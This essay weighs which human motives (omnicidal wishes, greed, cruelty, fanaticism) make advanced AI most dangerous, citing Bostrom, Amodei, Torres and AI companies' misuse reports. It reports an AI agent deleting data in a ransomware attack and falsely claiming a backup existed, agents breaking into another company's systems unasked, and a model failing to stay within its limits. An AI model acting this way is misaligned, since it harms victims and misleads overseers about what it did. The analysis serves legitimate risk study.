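Bostrom says it is an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. In a blog post replying to him, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the common warning that bombs, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims that the danger has been growing steadily, but it is less effective against Bostrom, because a black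 ball could arrive with no trend beforehand.

### Why the able and the willing have been different people

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei takes up the argument of Joy's essay and adds a reason why ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality. Such a person has a lot to lose and would seldom want to kill strangers. A disturbed loner may want to, and can carry out a school shooting, but lacks the training and persistence to do anything much worse. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated.

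There have been exceptions, such as Kaczynski and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and Amodei thinks they became famous partly because they were so unusual. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is more awkward for the argument. Amodei replies that we should expect this if only capable people can succeed. Suppose unskilled people were ten times as likely as skilled people to want a massacre, but only skilled people could carry one out. Every successful attacker would then be skilled, and a researcher who studied only successful attackers would misjudge who wanted to kill.

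The reply is logically sound, but it also means that we can learn little from the record of difficult attacks about how many unskilled people would attempt one if they could. Amodei looks instead at crimes that take little ability, such as school shootings, and predicts that people like those who commit them would do worse things if AI removed the obstacles. School shootings show that some people are willing to murder strangers and die doing it, but it is less clear whether they would want to kill a million people they will never see.

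Amodei has in mind an AI that would not just provide facts but guide an ordinary person for weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way. He compares it to technical support for a complicated computer problem. The loner would then have a virologist's ability without the career and temperament that usually come with it. Amodei worries most about biology, where an attack could kill millions and spread faster than a defence can be organised. He considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people.

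### Who would want it?

Torres imagines a button that would destroy the world and asks who would press it. Anyone who wanted to cause human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to survive. The Irish Republican Army, an example in Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), could not have won Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity.

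Four kinds of people remain. Apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved. Misguided moralists follow an ethical theory to a murderous conclusion. Torres's example is negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters morally. The philosopher R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this view seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead can't suffer. Radical ecologists want to eliminate humanity because it is damaging the planet. Idiosyncratic killers have private grievances, like school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before they die.

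Most people with the beliefs on this list are harmless. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which thinks the Earth would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion. In 2016 Torres knew of no notable group that had combined mass suicide with an attempt to kill everyone else, although some cults had killed themselves and others had hoped to bring on the end of the world. Torres still thinks it plausible that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed the button. This is a guess, since they had reason to hate their schoolmates, but nobody can know whether that hatred would have led them to kill everyone.

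The typology sorts people by why they would kill. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, adds a second classification, by what they would try to achieve:

- killing a large part of humanity
- destroying civilisation
- provoking worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Torres describes these aims as "largely orthogonal" to motives, so you can infer little about someone's aim from their motive. One radical ecologist might want every human dead so that other species can recover. Another, like Kaczynski, might want to end industrial society and regard any deaths as a side effect. One apocalyptic believer might start a war because he expects the faithful to survive it, while another believes that God wants nobody to survive. People with idiosyncratic grievances vary just as much. In 2004 a Colorado welder named Marvin Heemeyer, angry about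 a zoning dispute, spent two hours wrecking buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer. Nobody died except Heemeyer, who shot himself. Torres suggests that someone like him might one day hold the same grudge against civilisation as a whole.

People can want mass death for unrelated reasons. An ecologist might want it to rid nature of humans, and a moralist might want it to end suffering. Evidence that nature was recovering might change the ecologist's mind, but it would not change the moralist's.

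An attacker's aim affects what kind of attack to expect. A negative utilitarian should be unwilling to risk a plague that might kill only half of humanity, because the survivors would suffer terribly, and as Torres observes, such a person would want a weapon that was likely to kill everyone. Someone who wanted a world war would not need his own weapon of mass destruction if he could trick a government into using one of its own, so good communication between governments might stop him even where controls on laboratories would not. People who want to kill many others are also presumably more common than people who want to kill everyone, so an estimate of the size of one group should not be used for the other.

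### The arithmetic of rare motives

How can a motive this rare be a serious danger? Suppose that $N$ people are able to attempt a mass killing, and that each of them has the same small chance $p$ of attempting one in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a particular person does not try is $1 - p$, and the chance that nobody tries is $(1 - p)^N$. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

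$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Nobody knows the real values of $N$ or $p$. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Who is able | $N$ | $p$ per year | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained specialists only | 30,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Many ordinary people with AI help | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% |
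| The same people, if only 1 in 1,000 of the willing would persist | 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

The only difference between the first two rows is that more people are able to act, which turns a remote possibility into a near certainty even though people are equally murderous in both. Bostrom likewise notes that the probability of an act approaches one as the number of people who could independently choose it grows. A society could therefore become much more dangerous without anyone in it becoming more hateful.

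The table also shows that reducing the number of willing people helps more when few attempts are expected. Halving $p$ in the second row lowers the chance of an attempt only to 99.3%, because five attempts a year would still be expected. Halving it in the third row cuts the chance almost exactly in half. Reducing $N$ has the same effect as reducing $p$ by the same proportion, so an AI company that kept dangerous help from 99.9% of the people in the second row would also bring the chance down to 1%.

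If only one in a hundred of the attempts in the second row succeeded, the chance of a successful attack would be about 10% each year. But AI is expected to raise the success rate as well as the number of people able to try, so the success rate of past amateurs is a poor guide.

Torres applies the same formula to accidents. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of setting off a doomsday device by mistake, the chance of at least one doing so within the decade would be about 99%. This example is as hypothetical as the table, but it needs only 500 people because Torres assumes that mistakes are far more common than murderous intent.

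### Patience and taste

The third row of the table covers what Amodei calls the best objection to his argument, which he says he has rarely seen raised. The objection is that people who want to kill may not use AI for a biological attack, even if AI could help them carry one out. Most lone attackers are disturbed, and a project that takes months may need more patience than they have. A biological attack may also not appeal to them, because a disease might well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and offers nothing to someone with fantasies of military glory.

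Amodei adds that mass murderers seem to follow fashions, copying one another. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change. This pattern supports the objection, because it suggests that people do not simply choose the deadliest method available. It also suggests that the protection could disappear quickly, since one notorious biological attack might start a new fashion. Bostrom likewise expects more people to consider a kind of attack once someone has carried it out.

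Amodei calls would-be killers' lack of patience and taste for biological attacks "very flimsy protection", because disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none. He adds that some attackers have already used AI, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists can also be very patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. Biology might eventually allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would attract killers who are put off by indiscriminate methods. Even if very few people want to kill as many others as possible, one of them could cause mass death by acting on that wish.

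The part about ideological terrorists is the most persuasive, because they are known to have the patience that, according to the objection, is missing. One person is enough, but the wait for that person could be long. With the invented figures in the third row, where one in a thousand of the willing persists, it would average a hundred years. If one in a hundred persisted, the yearly chance would be about 10%, and if one in ten did, it would be 63%. The disagreement between Amodei and a sceptic could be only about this fraction, which nobody has measured. Amodei says he would bet against an attack following as soon as it became possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when it is added up over millions of people and several years.

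Even on the sceptic's figures, the yearly risk rises from 0.3% to more than 1% when everyone else becomes able to try, if the specialists already have the patience they need, as their training suggests. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to nearly 10%. The objection is also strongest for AI that guides a person through months of work. An AI that could do most of the work itself, using automated equipment, would require much less patience. It would not, however, make a plague more appealing to someone who wanted to die in a gunfight.

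### Independence and a constant chance

The near certainty in the second row depends on two assumptions that are probably false. One is independence, meaning that no person's decision affects anyone else's and no common cause affects them all. People who copy one another or plan together violate this assumption. Suppose nobody attempts anything in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a hundred people copy one another. The average is still ten attempts a year, but the chance of at least one in any given year is only 10%. Most years are safer than the formula implies, but the bad year is much worse, because hospitals and police forces might cope with one attack but not with a hundred.

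The assumption of independence also fails when an attack needs several people. Five accomplices must find one another and keep the secret, and any of them may back out or talk to the police. Counting each of them as someone who could carry out the attack alone would overstate the danger. AI would strengthen the argument if it did the accomplices' work, just as it would make a coup easier by replacing soldiers and officials.

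The other assumption is that $p$ stays constant. It can vary from person to person, because when the chances are this small the result depends almost entirely on their average. But the average may differ between specialists and newly able people, and it will be higher among the newly able if Amodei is right that training goes with a reluctance to kill. The table uses the same $p$ for both groups, so it may understate how much the risk would grow.

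*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković's comment on Bostrom's paper, argues that who belongs to the apocalyptic residual can change with the conditions people live under. Ćirković thinks that totalitarian rule and ideologies have driven a significant part of the residual to extremism. His main illustration is fictional. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a young scientist sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is not evidence of how often it occurs. It would also connect the danger from would-be killers with the danger from would-be rulers, because a government that used mass surveillance to catch the killers might create more of them by oppressing everyone else.

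Not knowing $p$ causes a further problem, because a mistake about it applies to the whole population at once. Suppose an analyst thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 billion. If 100 million people are able to make an attempt, the first value makes one almost certain and the second gives a chance of 0.1%, so the analyst should put the overall chance at about 50%. Averaging the two values of $p$ before applying the formula would give 99.3%, which is far too high. A single year without an attempt would be strong evidence for the lower value, but the analyst could get that evidence only after 100 million people had the ability to try.

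## The case that the pursuit of money is the main danger

Greed is common, but nobody knows how many people would kill millions if they could. People already use AI to make money illegally, and AI companies have published accounts of how they do it. Far more people want money than want to rule a country or end the world, so even if each of them did only a little harm, the total could be large.

Criminals and the companies that build advanced AI both pursue money in ways that could endanger others. Criminals steal and extort knowing that they are hurting people, and their record is better documented. The companies control far more capable systems. Most of their staff wish nobody any harm, but competition may push them to take risks on everyone's behalf.

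### What criminals and states have done with AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's AI model, Claude, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal let Claude choose which data to steal, set the ransoms based on the victims' financial records, and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

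Other operations had nothing to do with money. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company discovered in September 2025. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80–90% of the work. A longer report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarises its cases on surveillance and weapons. The table shows eight operations from these disclosures.

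| Disclosed | Actor | Apparent motive | What the actor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A cybercriminal | Money | Stole data and demanded ransoms |
| August 2025 | North Korean operatives | Money for their government | Got remote jobs at large American technology companies under false identities |
| November 2025 | A group linked to the Chinese state | Espionage | Targeted companies and government bodies |
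| September 2026 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Money | Stole customer data and threatened to leak it |
| September 2026 | Russian-speaking operators | Espionage | Spied on Ukrainian and European officials and drone makers |
| September 2026 | A lone French-speaking activist | Politics | Took about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions |
| September 2026 | A consultant in Mali | Probably a fee | Built a surveillance system |
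| September 2026 | A unit in northern Yemen | Military strength | Tried to develop rockets and missiles |

The North Korean case shows that money can be a means to something else. The operatives' pay went to a government under international sanctions, and that government could spend it however it liked.

Other developers have published similar accounts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malware and composing deceptive messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Groups that seemed to work for states also used it for covert propaganda.

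### What the companies' reports leave out

These cases don't show what share of misuse is for money. The largest count, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts the accounts by technique, not by motive. The most common use of AI, by 69% of the accounts, was to develop tools for an attack, which a thief, a spy or a vandal might do.

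Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They chose accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify their techniques, so the 832 may not be typical even of the accounts it banned.

The September 2026 report is even less suitable for estimating how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Punto Informatico's *Claude usato per sviluppare armi, sorveglianza e truffe* counts six cases of conventional weapons, five of biological research and one scam, a set of more than 20 dating apps in which an AI persona coaxed users into paying. Because of how Anthropic selected the cases, these counts don't show that people use Claude to develop weapons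 six times as often as to run scams.

A company can report only what it detects. If a developer releases a model's internal parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own computer, where no AI company can see what they do. Companies also choose what to publish for their own reasons. The radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that Anthropic's report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. The report also accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying Claude. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in looking vigilant and making its competitors look bad, although this does not make the cases false.

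The actors' motives are harder still to establish. Money is probably the easiest to recognise, because an extortionist has to tell the victim what he wants, while a spy tries to go unnoticed. Skill used to be a clue, because only states could carry out certain operations, but Anthropic says that technical sophistication no longer reveals who is behind an attack. It attributes one espionage operation to a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. The group scouted foreign governments' networks but concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. The students may have been working for the state or practising for a career. In the biological cases, unwire.hk reports, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether they intended any harm.

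### Ransomware that payment could not undo

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can charge for the key. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware operation from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how an AI agent got into a database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a note demanding bitcoin. When one of its login attempts failed, the agent produced a correction within 31 seconds.

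The description "run entirely by a language model" needs qualification. Clark later explained that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* notes that most of what is known about the case comes from Sysdig's own research.

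The attack made little sense as extortion. The agent displayed the key once and never stored it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address was a standard example from bitcoin's technical documentation. It also belongs to a working wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the model had reproduced it from its training data or the operator had supplied it. The agent then deleted whole databases and claimed in a comment that the data had been backed up on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

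In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes the analyst Aaron Walton, who thinks the operator was an unskilled person who failed to arrange for the key or the payment. The same facts would also fit a saboteur who left the ransom note as a disguise. Sysdig has since reported that the operator deployed ransomware built to destroy AI models, which makes sabotage somewhat more plausible. If Walton is right, a person who wanted money caused damage without making any, because the agent destroyed the one thing the victim might have paid for.

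### Why profit both limits harm and spreads it

Extortion requires victims who are alive, able to pay and convinced that paying will help. Fewer people will pay a gang that bankrupts its victims, or that takes the money and never restores their data. The extortionist of 2025 had good reason to study the victims' finances, because demanding more than they could pay would have earned nothing.

People who want money will also take it from other sources. One attacker in the 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into and extorted. Companies offer these rewards partly to give people a financial reason to be honest. This attacker kept extorting anyway, presumably because extortion paid much better.

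These limits weaken as attacks become cheaper. An extortionist who cares only about money will attack when

$$qR > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the victim pays, $R$ is the ransom and $c$ is the cost of the attack, including the risk of punishment. Suppose the ransom is $100,000. If an attack costs $10,000, the extortionist needs more than one victim in ten to pay. If it costs $10, one in 10,000 is enough. Clark thinks the cost comes close to zero for someone running an agent on stolen access to AI. Such a person can afford to be careless, attack people who have almost nothing, and ruin the reputation for restoring data on which other gangs depend.

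Profitable methods also spread, because criminals copy them and sell them to one another. In 2025 Anthropic found that someone was selling ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have made it work without Claude. A Russian-speaking criminal in the 2026 report had stolen data from a hotel booking or payment business and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The criminal then targeted AI companies to get an unreleased version of Claude, found one method that worked and tried it on about thirty companies in roughly four days, but every attempt to get the model failed.

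Criminals now steal and sell access to AI itself. Anthropic explains that a thief with a customer's credentials can resell them, run attacks at the customer's expense and make the customer look responsible. Some sellers also cheat their buyers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' credentials while they used the service.

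The political activist in the table ran his whole campaign for a month on stolen access that he had found himself. Someone with less skill could buy the same access from a broker, who has no reason to ask what it is for. People who pursue money can therefore supply access to people who have other motives.

### Could the criminal trade cause a catastrophe nobody in it wanted?

A seller who charges $1,200 for a dangerous tool earns the same amount whether the buyer extorts a dentist or shuts down a hospital. The seller may be horrified by the second outcome, but the price does nothing to discourage it. A commercial market also weakens the objection that many would-be killers lack the patience for a long project, because they could buy a service that saves them much of the work, just as ransomware buyers avoid having to learn to program.

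Such a trade is more likely to supply computer attacks than plagues. Happe and colleagues note that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, while starting to use an off-the-shelf AI model costs very little. A seller of biological weapons would also have few customers, since hardly anyone can make money from an epidemic. The seller might also catch the disease.

An extortionist might also cause a disaster directly. Affiliates of ShinyHunters who broke into an energy company claimed that they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They wanted a ransom and had no apparent interest in the electricity supply. But someone who used such control to pressure a company might cause damage that he could not stop. If he left the decision to an AI agent, he might not know what it was about to do. The July 2026 case is a small example of an agent doing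 irreversible damage that probably did not help the person who deployed it.

On the other hand, several governments would hunt a gang that caused mass deaths, and it would probably never collect its money. Criminals therefore have good reason to avoid hospitals and power grids, though emergency services were among the victims in 2025. None of the operations in these reports came close to causing a catastrophe. Criminals who want money seem much more likely to sell tools to someone who causes one than to cause one themselves.

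### Companies that mean no harm

AI companies are in a different position, because the systems they are building to sell might cause a disaster. The argument is that competition can lead decent people at these companies to accept risks they would refuse if they had no competitors.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to delay a new AI system for three months of safety work. A company that goes ahead alone takes $10 billion of business from the other. Each company that goes ahead adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, including $100 billion for the owners of each company. These numbers are invented. The table shows what the first company can expect to gain or lose.

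| | Second company waits | Second company goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **First company waits** | 0 | –$11 billion |
| **First company goes ahead** | +$9 billion | –$2 billion |

The first company is $9 billion better off if it goes ahead, whatever the second company does. The second can reason the same way, so both go ahead, and each expects to end up $2 billion worse off than if both had waited. Each decision to go ahead also costs the world an expected $100 billion, nearly all of which falls on people who had no say.

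The result depends heavily on how much of the disaster the owners expect to suffer themselves. If they valued their own loss at more than $1 trillion, a 1% chance of it would outweigh the $10 billion of business, and they would do better to wait. People who run AI companies would die in a human extinction, so they have a strong selfish reason to avoid one. But they may disagree about how likely it is. A company that puts the chance at one in a million will go ahead when a more worried company would wait, and its competitors then have to decide whether to let it win.

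A company has less time to profit from a lead if others can copy its work. unwire.hk reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distillation, which here means secretly training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic says the largest campaign, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The Chinese government has called similar accusations by American agencies groundless. If Anthropic is right, a delay of three months could use up much of the time in which a new model earns more than its imitators.

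A company that knowingly sells a system to people who will do harm with it is misusing AI. If the system instead escapes the company's control, the harm comes from misalignment, though the rush to make money may be why nobody prevented it. Studying only malicious people would miss both possibilities.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, had included a public promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

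A company that stops while its competitors continue loses business and removes only its own contribution to the risk. If it is more careful than they are, stopping may increase the risk, because people who take fewer precautions will then have the most capable systems. Amodei's belief that democracies must stay ahead of China would also make his company reluctant to stop alone.

The news site Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Critics can object that Anthropic's new promise to pause applies mainly when keeping it is easy. A company with a long lead can stop for months and still be first, but the promise lapses in a close race, when everyone is tempted to skip safety work. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. If every company adopted the same rule, each could justify continuing by pointing to the others.

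This episode is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, but not that greed was the motive. Someone who cared only about safety and accepted the argument about careless competitors would make the same change as someone who cared only about revenue. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to see what companies do when safety costs them money.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did delay work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being asked to, after which OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outsiders.

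OpenAI went further in September, when it paused all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use of them with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. Meta also delayed a model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited safety and security concerns.

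These decisions are hard to reconcile with the view that competition always forces companies to press ahead. OpenAI gave up sales by not releasing a new product, even though its competitors were close behind. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after weakening its promise to pause, so a company's policy may not be a good guide to its behaviour, whether that policy is strict or weak.

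But the pauses at OpenAI followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company. A business whose product attacks strangers can expect lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, so even someone who cared only about profit might have stopped for a while. Most of the delays with a known length lasted weeks. Companies will accept some delay to deal with a visible danger, but these cases don't show that any company would stop for long because of a danger that its customers and investors could not yet see.

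In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for companies to coordinate how fast they proceed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed controlling. Their position fits the example of the two companies, which both do better if both wait. A promise to wait would not change the incentives in that example, since each company would still gain $9 billion by breaking it. A penalty of more than $9 billion for going ahead would make waiting the better choice whatever the other company did.

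### From monopoly to rule

A company that wants a monopoly wants customers who have nowhere else to go, while someone who wants political domination wants people who cannot refuse an order. The monopolist will overcharge people, but it has no reason to imprison them and may not care how they vote. It also usually needs courts to enforce its contracts and a public rich enough to buy its products.

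The pursuit of profit begins to merge with the pursuit of power when the government threatens a company's monopoly. A company that expects a legislature to break it up can protect its profits only by influencing the legislature. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who eventually gets rid of his board, but at the start he may want only to protect the business. If officials come to depend on the company's systems for their work, they will also find it hard to resist its influence.

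Superintelligence could remove the monopolist's need for customers. People want money because it gets others to make things and do things for them. The owner of machines that could make and do almost everything would have little use for other people's money, and so no commercial reason to care whether they were prosperous or even alive. The need for customers makes greed safer than hatred, and that restraint would be gone. This could happen only if AI replaced nearly all human work, but several companies hope to build AI that can do so.

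A person can also help someone else to rule by selling him the means. unwire.hk describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system bypasses a law that requires a court order before the networks hand over certain records. Anthropic believes that the consultant had links to Mali's state security agency. Twenty-five years ago, a government would have needed many technicians to build this, and one of them might have objected. Anthropic can block the consultant's account, but the system will keep working because it runs on a model installed on site.

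## The case that cruelty and fanaticism make the worst outcomes

An extortionist can stop hurting people once they pay, and a would-be ruler can stop once they obey him. A ruler who enjoys other people's pain, or believes his enemies deserve it, has no such reason to stop. Cruelty and fanaticism are therefore arguably the motives to fear most, because a superintelligence could let such a ruler make huge numbers of people suffer for as long as he wished, which might be worse than killing them.

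Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that cruel and callous people often seek power, may be better than others at getting it, and do more harm with it. Althaus later worked with other co-authors on fanaticism, which can lead people who aren't cruel to do terrible things.

### Four dark traits

Malevolence is a marked tendency to harm others or disregard their welfare. Althaus and Baumann describe it by four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

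- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration
- psychopathy: boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, with little guilt or empathy
- sadism: pleasure in other people's pain

Of the four traits, only sadism makes suffering a goal in itself. A Machiavellian who could get what he wanted without hurting anyone would have no reason to hurt them. All four are matters of degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy an opponent's embarrassment, but few would enjoy watching torture.

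People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. The psychologist Morten Moshagen and colleagues therefore proposed a general "Dark Factor". Other psychologists infer general intelligence in much the same way, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Althaus and Baumann have in mind people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had a film made of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched it again and again.

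### From dark traits to power and harm

A later article, *What is malevolence?*, gathers evidence that dark traits are associated with ambition. In one study it cites, people who scored higher on any of the four traits tended to want power more.

Many people who want power fail to get it. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison or homeless, and narcissists can lose support when others see through their charm. Callous people with good self-control have a better chance of gaining power, because they can plan, manipulate and break rules that hold others back. In one study, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of the Dark Factor. The difference is sizeable, but politicians differ from students in age and much else, and the comparison does not show whether the higher-scoring candidates won.

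There is less evidence about who keeps power. Some studies link dark traits to success in business and politics, but little research directly examines which leaders last. Holding office may also change people's characters, so it is hard to tell whether a cruel leader was already cruel when seeking power or became cruel by holding it.

Althaus and Baumann observe that leaders with pronounced dark traits were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities in history. They admit that hindsight may exaggerate the connection, because historians look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions. A comparison of Soviet leaders is better evidence, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. It is still imperfect, because Stalin's successors inherited a regime that had already crushed its opponents.

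Advanced AI could make a leader's personality matter more. A reckless person in charge of an AI project might ignore signs that the system was misaligned. A leader who readily makes threats could turn a dispute between two AI-equipped states into a war. If a sadist gained control of the whole world, nobody could restrain him.

### Why the most dangerous people can pass the test

Psychologists usually measure dark traits by asking people about themselves, in questionnaires or interviews. Someone who wants to run an AI company can easily guess which answers would count against him. Other people believe their own false answers, such as a narcissist who thinks that only he can save the world and so doesn't report this as a fault.

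Asking people who know someone makes it harder for him to fake the results, but they may not know him as well as they think. *What is malevolence?* cites a study of 91 leaders whose subordinates rated them for psychopathy. The correlation between the leaders' ratings of themselves and their subordinates' ratings was only 0.26, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. In a study of 259 couples, the correlation between women's ratings of how manipulative their partners were and the men's ratings of themselves was 0.32. One man who talks publicly about his narcissism says he hid it from his therapist for two years.

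Clinical diagnosis has a different weakness. A widely used checklist for psychopathy covers both callousness and impulsiveness, and critics think it relies too much on criminal behaviour. It is therefore best at finding people who have already been in trouble. Althaus and Baumann worry more about callous people who control themselves, since such people have no reason to see a therapist and seldom get caught committing a crime.

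Estimates of how many people have these traits depend heavily on the definition. A review of 16 samples put psychopathy at 4.5% of adults across all the tests used, but at 1.2% on that checklist. An analysis of a survey of 43,093 American adults put narcissistic personality disorder at 6.2% when at least one symptom had to cause distress or problems in daily life, and at 1.0% when every symptom had to. The stricter rule is less useful here, because a narcissist whose traits cause him no trouble is more likely to rise to power.

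Althaus and Baumann would like a test for malevolence that nobody can fake, perhaps a brain scan that detects pleasure at another person's pain. This would require considerable scientific progress, and even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidates for high office are dangerously malevolent, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 27 dangerous people and 97 harmless ones, and miss three. These numbers are invented, but any test for a rare trait has this problem. A government could also use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

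### "Would like to make some people suffer"

*What is malevolence?* reports that 10.3% of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries agreed, and another 6.4% strongly agreed, that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. The statement was one of 16 that together measure the Dark Factor. The article credits the data to a 2024 study by Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler on how dark traits show in people's political preferences.

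| Statement | "Dark" response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| I would take a punch if someone I disliked got two | Agree or strongly agree | 21.1% |
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree or strongly agree | 16.7% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.8% |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffer | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.4% |

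The second statement does not specify who would suffer, so a respondent might have been thinking of a man who had abused her child. Someone who does not believe in hell may have read the phrase as a figure of speech. Some people also answer surveys carelessly or as a joke. The article allows that perhaps 4% of respondents were insincere, but argues that more people would hide such a wish than invent one.

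The other responses suggest that many of the people who wanted to make some people suffer are vengeful rather than generally cruel. Only 11.8% of all respondents denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. So at least 4.9% of all respondents, about three in ten of those who wanted to make some people suffer, had that wish but did not deny the discomfort. In 2021, over 12% of people in a long-running German survey said that they take revenge when someone seriously wrongs them.

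A single statement is a poor measure of character, and far fewer people give dark answers throughout. More than two million people have taken a version of the test on the researchers' website. Someone who gave the dark answer to all 16 statements but never chose "strongly" would score at about the 97th percentile. These visitors chose to take the test, so they may not be typical.

The 16.7% figure is good evidence that the wish to make somebody suffer is fairly common. It does not show how many people would act on that wish, and it is even weaker evidence of how many want to harm humanity in general. But someone who controlled a superintelligence could hurt an enemy with no effort and no risk of punishment, a chance most people never get.

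### The three parts of fanaticism

Althaus and Baumann acknowledged in 2020 that fanatical ideologies had plausibly done much more harm than the personalities of individual leaders. They focused on personality partly because tens of millions of people were already working against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. Althaus and other co-authors later defined fanaticism by three characteristics that occur together.

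The first feature of fanaticism is dogmatic certainty, usually based on an authority believed to be infallible, such as a holy book, a party or a leader. The second is dividing humanity into a good "us" and an evil "them" who are thought to deserve hatred and punishment. The third is a readiness to use any means, including unlimited violence.

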